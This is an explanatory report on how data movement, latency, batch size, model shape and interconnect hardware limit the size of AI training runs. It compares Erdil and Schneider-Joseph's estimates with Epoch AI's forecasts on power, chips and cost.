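Smaller experiments give conflicting results for very large batches. In *Muon* (2025), the Muon optimizer needs less data than AdamW, and the saving grows with batch size. In *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025), Muon's lead narrows at the largest batches in a test on a model with 320 million parameters. Measurement problems may explain part of the conflict. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) points out that researchers often read the critical batch size off a bend in a graph, although a curve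 can have several bends or show diminishing returns from the start.

A better optimizer could enlarge the batch by the same factor at every scale or make it grow faster with scale. Faster growth would matter far more for the limits, but Schaipp leaves the optimizer's effect on the growth law to future work.

### Depth against width

The assumption about depth has even less evidence behind it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted the rule layers = 3.67 × (parameters in millions)^0.27 to the models in Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla study. It matches those models closely, but Hoffmann and colleagues never tested whether these depths were the best ones, and Epoch AI calls the rule weak evidence for how developers will build future models. The rule gives about 70 layers for a model with 50 billion parameters, 300 for one at the utilization limit and 800 for one at the latency wall.

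If developers kept models at 100 blocks while the batch grew with the sixth root of compute, the closed formulas would put the utilization limit at 5e30 FLOP and the latency wall at 2e35 FLOP. Epoch AI considers this less likely than faster batch growth.

Zhang and colleagues enlarged a 12-layer model from 151 million to 604 million parameters, once by quadrupling the number of layers and once by doubling the width. As batch size grew, the number of training steps fell in the same way for both, so a wide, shallow model seems to tolerate batches as large as a deep one does, while its serial chain is shorter. How shallow developers can make a very large model depends on how much capability it would lose. The experiment doesn't settle that, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on it.

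### Sparser models

In a mixture-of-experts model with E equal experts per block, each token uses only 1/E of the parameters. The latency wall still allows the same number of parameters, since every token must pass through every block. But the model does less arithmetic per token, so the largest run, measured in FLOP, is E times smaller. Because the limits rise with the square of the batch size, sparsity permits larger runs only if the usable batch grows faster than the square root of E. With 16 experts, the batch must be more than four times as large.

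Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did not know whether sparse models tolerate such batches. Their simulator assumes that batch size grows with exactly the square root of E, at which the gain and the loss cancel. The higher limits it gives for sparse models on the A100 and H100 must therefore have another cause, probably depth. At equal compute, each expert is narrower than the matrices of a dense model, and the simulator gives narrower models fewer layers.

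If Zhang and colleagues' law also applies to sparse models, the square root overestimates how much larger their batches can be. At a given compute and 20 tokens per parameter, using 16 experts means four times as much training data, which by this law allows a batch only about twice as large. However, whether sparse models should have 20 tokens per parameter, counting the parameters of all the experts, is an open question. Zhou and colleagues' growing batch helped both dense and sparse Qwen3 models, but they used the same batch sizes for both, so their result doesn't show that sparse models tolerate larger ones.

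### Tokens per parameter

Developers can also change the amount of data. Using more tokens per parameter lowers the limits in inverse proportion if the batch size stays fixed, but by less if the extra data allows larger batches. With Zhang and colleagues' law for batch size and the Chinchilla pattern for depth, using five times as many tokens per parameter lowers the limits by a factor of only 1.7.

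Training on less data raises the limits, and a moderate reduction takes little extra compute. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024. By their formula, which Schaipp quotes, a 2e28 FLOP run with 5 tokens per parameter instead of 20 would need about 9% more compute to reach the same loss. This change would make both limits four times higher if the batch size stayed the same, or about 1.6 times higher if it shrank along with the data. At 1.25 tokens per parameter, the extra compute rises to about 65%.

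The greater cost comes after training, because at equal training compute, a model with a quarter of the tokens per parameter has twice as many parameters and so costs about twice as much to run.

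## Faster networks and how near training has come

Better hardware can raise the limits without any change to batches or models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated hypothetical versions of the H100 server. In one, they divided every latency by ten, both inside the chip and in the network. In another, they linked any number of chips at the speed of NVLink, the connection that normally joins only the eight chips of one server. The table gives the utilization limit in each case for three-month runs of models without experts.

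| Hardware | Limit |
|---|---|
| Standard H100 servers | 2e28 FLOP |
| A tenth of the latency | 1e29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed everywhere | 4e29 FLOP |
| A tenth of the latency and NVLink speed everywhere | 5e31 FLOP |
| A tenth of the latency and unlimited network bandwidth | 9e31 FLOP |

The two improvements raise the limit 5-fold and 20-fold separately but 2,500-fold together, because each removes the obstacle that limits the other's effect. On standard H100 servers, the shortest efficient multiplication takes about 104 microseconds because of how fast the network can supply data, while the minimum set by latency is 9 microseconds. Lowering that minimum to 0.9 microseconds alone leaves the network as slow as before. Faster links alone allow much shorter multiplications, but only down to the 9-microsecond minimum.

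Latency is the harder of the two to improve. A tenfold cut would make it only a few times as long as a single memory access, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that anything like present technology can go lower. According to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

Elsewhere in the paper, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph write that better interconnects may add at most two orders of magnitude, which is less than the simulated 2,500-fold increase. The smaller figure comes from the latency formula, in which a tenfold cut in latency raises the bound for a busy cluster a hundredfold, from 3e30 to 3e32 FLOP. This assumes a network already fast enough to reach 3e30. The simulated 5e31 is well within the higher bound. However, the paper's conclusion gives the two orders of magnitude right after the estimate of 2e28, and a hundredfold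 increase from there falls short of the simulated result.

### When bandwidth stops mattering

NVIDIA's SuperPOD configuration provided part of this faster network when the paper appeared. It connects H100 servers with NVLink, so each server can receive 900 billion 16-bit numbers a second from the others, 4.5 times as many as over InfiniBand. The sides of the smallest efficient piece of a weight matrix shrink in proportion, from 26,400 to 5,900, so the piece holds a twentieth as many weights.

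Pieces this small fit into the fast memory on the processors. A server that handles one block stores a piece of each of the block's two matrices, plus the gradients for both. If the pieces are 26,400 on a side, that is 2.8 billion numbers, but the fast memory on one server's processors holds only 487 million. At 5,900 on a side, it is about 140 million. The processors then no longer have to fetch weights from main memory for every microbatch, and the minimum number of tokens per multiplication drops from 591 to 16.

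Bandwidth alone would now allow a run of 1e34 FLOP, with each multiplication taking about 0.14 microseconds. But no multiplication can take less than 9 microseconds, so latency lowers the limit to 3e30 FLOP. That limit is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the fast links reach every server that shares a weight matrix. At 3e30 FLOP there would be thousands of these servers, while the SuperPOD in the paper's example has 32. The simulator, which adds latency to other delays, gives a limit of 4e29 FLOP even with NVLink everywhere.

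### Racks that work as one chip

NVIDIA has since extended NVLink to larger groups of chips. Its GB200 NVL72 rack connects 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, and NVIDIA says the rack acts like a single GPU. Microsoft is filling its new data centers with these racks, according to CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says*.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula treats a server as one large chip, so it can treat a rack the same way. NVIDIA lists 360 petaFLOP a second of 16-bit arithmetic for the rack, but this assumes matrices in which half the numbers are zero. For ordinary matrices, the rack performs 180 petaFLOP a second, or 9e16 multiply-accumulates. Its memory moves 576 trillion bytes a second. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* counts 72 network connections of 400 gigabits a second each. The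 rack's successor, the GB300 NVL72, has the same 16-bit arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, but NVIDIA gives each chip 800 gigabits a second of network bandwidth.

The first two rows below repeat the paper's results. The last two are new calculations that use the paper's formula and its baseline of 4 million tokens per batch, 100 blocks and three months.

| System | Network (numbers/s) | Side of piece | Tokens | One multiplication | Limit from bandwidth |
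|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX H100 | 2.0e11 | 26,400 | 591 | 104 µs | 2e28 FLOP |
| DGX H100 in SuperPOD | 9.0e11 | 5,900 | 16 | 0.14 µs | 1e34 FLOP |
| GB200 NVL72 | 1.8e12 | 66,700 | 625 | 31 µs | 2.2e29 FLOP |
| GB300 NVL72 | 3.6e12 | 33,300 | 625 | 7.7 µs | 3.5e30 FLOP |

The GB200 rack raises the limit elevenfold over the H100 server, entirely because its group of chips is larger. A Blackwell chip has 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, but the same connection to the rest of the cluster. A server with eight Blackwell chips would have a limit of only about 3e27 FLOP. A rack has nine times as many chips, so it can hold a larger piece of each matrix. In the formula, the limit rises with the square of the group's size, so the rack's limit is 81 times that of the eight-chip Blackwell server.

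The GB300's doubled network speed raises the bandwidth limit another 16-fold. Its multiplications would then take less than 9 microseconds, so latency sets the limit at 3e30 FLOP, as in the SuperPOD. The two limits are so close that the delays from bandwidth and latency would probably add up, making the real limit somewhat lower.

Lower precision can undo much of this gain. These chips perform 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, but if the network traffic and the running totals of the gradients stay at 16 bits, the faster arithmetic lowers the GB200 limit 16-fold, to about 1.4e28 FLOP. Reducing the traffic to 8 bits as well returns the limit to 2.2e29 FLOP. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, which has recently started shipping according to Epoch AI, will raise the limit only if its network and memory keep up with its arithmetic.

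### Training across several sites

A cluster at the GB200 limit would have about 153,000 racks, or 11 million chips. It would need about 30 gigawatts, based on Epoch AI's figure of roughly 200 kilowatts per rack, including cooling and other overheads. The largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 had about 1 gigawatt for its computing equipment. A developer without enough power at one site could spread a training run over several.

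In its study of decentralized training, Epoch AI models a 5e28 FLOP run spread across 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States. The sites have 10 gigawatts of power in total and are connected by a 4,800 km ring of optical cable. They divide the work by data parallelism, so only gradients travel between them. The model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, a 100-day run leaves 4.8 seconds for each step. Exchanging the gradients takes about 220 milliseconds, of which 24 are for the signal to travel around the ring and the rest are for sending the data at 6 petabits a second. This adds at most five days to the run. The network costs about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

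The plan depends heavily on its batch size, which is about four times what Zhang and colleagues' law gives for that much data. Smaller batches would require more frequent exchanges. In an August 2024 report on how far training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI calculated that synchronizing over an 11,000 km loop takes at least 110 milliseconds, the limit set by the speed of light in the cable. With one exchange per step and the paper's batch size of 4 million tokens and training time of three months, this delay alone would limit a run to about 2.5e28 FLOP.

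Synchronizing less often avoids this problem. Each site takes many steps on its own copy of the model before the sites combine their results, so they need much less bandwidth and wait for long-distance signals much less often. Within each site, however, layers and steps still run in order, and each takes as long as in a single data center. The serial chain becomes shorter only if each site takes fewer steps. The sites would then process more tokens in parallel, and how much that helps again depends on how large a batch the training can use.

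Epoch AI's plan also assumes that engineers have already solved the problem of coordinating chips inside each data center. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's utilization limit concerns this problem, so moving part of the cluster elsewhere does not remove the limit.

### The largest runs so far

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish such figures, so newer models may have used more. Grok 4's total is 1/40 of the H100 limit and less than 1/400 of the GB200 limit. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they will pass the H100 limit in late 2027 and the GB200 limit in early 2029.

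Data centers already have the capacity for larger runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4 every month. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, so this amounts to about 1.4e27 FLOP in three months. Lee expected Colossus 2, in Tennessee, to have more than twice that capacity by the end of 2026. For Microsoft's larger Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Lee projected over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 1.4e28 FLOP in three months.

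That date has slipped. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the Wisconsin site's fourth building would start operating by late 2027, but in November 2026 Epoch AI put completion in the second quarter of 2028. Its power estimate also fell from 3.3 gigawatts to 2.3, but the newer figure covers only the computing equipment, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the site will have less capacity. If the site reaches the capacity Lee projected, a three-month run there would still fall slightly short of the H100 limit, and the limit for racks like the GB200 is about ten times higher.

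Part of this capacity will go to work that the paper does not model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and learns from the successful ones. Epoch AI expects generating these answers and synthetic data to use much of a 10-gigawatt cluster's compute, and considers both tasks easier to parallelize than ordinary training. Separate copies of the model can write different answers without exchanging gradients, so total compute can grow further before the paper's limits apply. But reinforcement learning also has steps that must run in sequence, because a model writes each token after the previous one. At 100 tokens a second, an answer of 30,000 tokens takes five minutes, and a gradient step that waits for the answer takes at least as long.

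### Power, chips and money

Epoch AI's August 2024 report appeared three months before the paper and used Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's latency measurements. It compared data movement with other constraints and estimated the largest training run each would allow by 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power across several sites | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
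| Chip production | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency wall | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, with power as the tightest constraint and chip production next. Such a run would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. Since a single developer might obtain only a fifth of the world's supply, Epoch AI estimated that the total supply would have to be close to 100 million.

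Epoch AI's range for the latency wall includes the paper's 2e31 FLOP, but Epoch AI used quite different inputs. It assumed batches of 60 million tokens and runs of nine months, which together would raise the paper's figure about 2,000-fold. Its other assumptions lower the figure almost as much. Epoch AI allowed 9.2 microseconds for an all-reduce inside a server, twice the paper's network allowance, and counted eight successive multiplications per layer instead of four. It also let depth grow with the cube root of the parameter count. For a model with 700 trillion parameters, these assumptions imply about 850 layers and a wall at 6e31 FLOP. With slower communication between servers, an example cluster of 300 million H100s reaches only 7e30 FLOP. The two estimates agree largely because the differences in their assumptions cancel out, so the agreement is weak evidence for either.

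The August report's forecast of 2e29 FLOP by 2030 is ten times the paper's utilization limit, but the two are compatible. For data movement inside a cluster, the report gives only the scale at which latency makes a run impossible, with no estimate of when chips start to waste capacity. It also allows for better chips and for runs of up to nine months, and these two changes alone raise the H100 limit to about 2e29.

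A 2e29 FLOP training run would be inefficient but possible, even on H100s and within three months. If utilization falls as slowly as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect, the run would need roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as many chips as it would at full efficiency.

Cost is likely to be the greater obstacle at these sizes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 1e30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at prices from September 2024, when an H100 rented for about $3.50 an hour. At that hourly rate, a run at the H100 limit would cost about $20 billion and one at the latency wall about $20 trillion, even if every chip ran at its full 16-bit speed. Buying the racks for a cluster at the GB200 limit would cost about $460 billion, at Epoch AI's estimate of $3 million per rack. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph see a favourable side to this, because if better networks allow efficient runs of 1e30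 FLOP, cost may stop growth before data movement does.

The supply of computing power is also growing more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that growth in training compute will slow as developers come to depend on new data centers and chip factories, which take longer to build. If the largest runs grew only 2.5-fold a year after Grok 4, they would reach the H100 limit in mid-2029 and the GB200 limit around the start of 2032.
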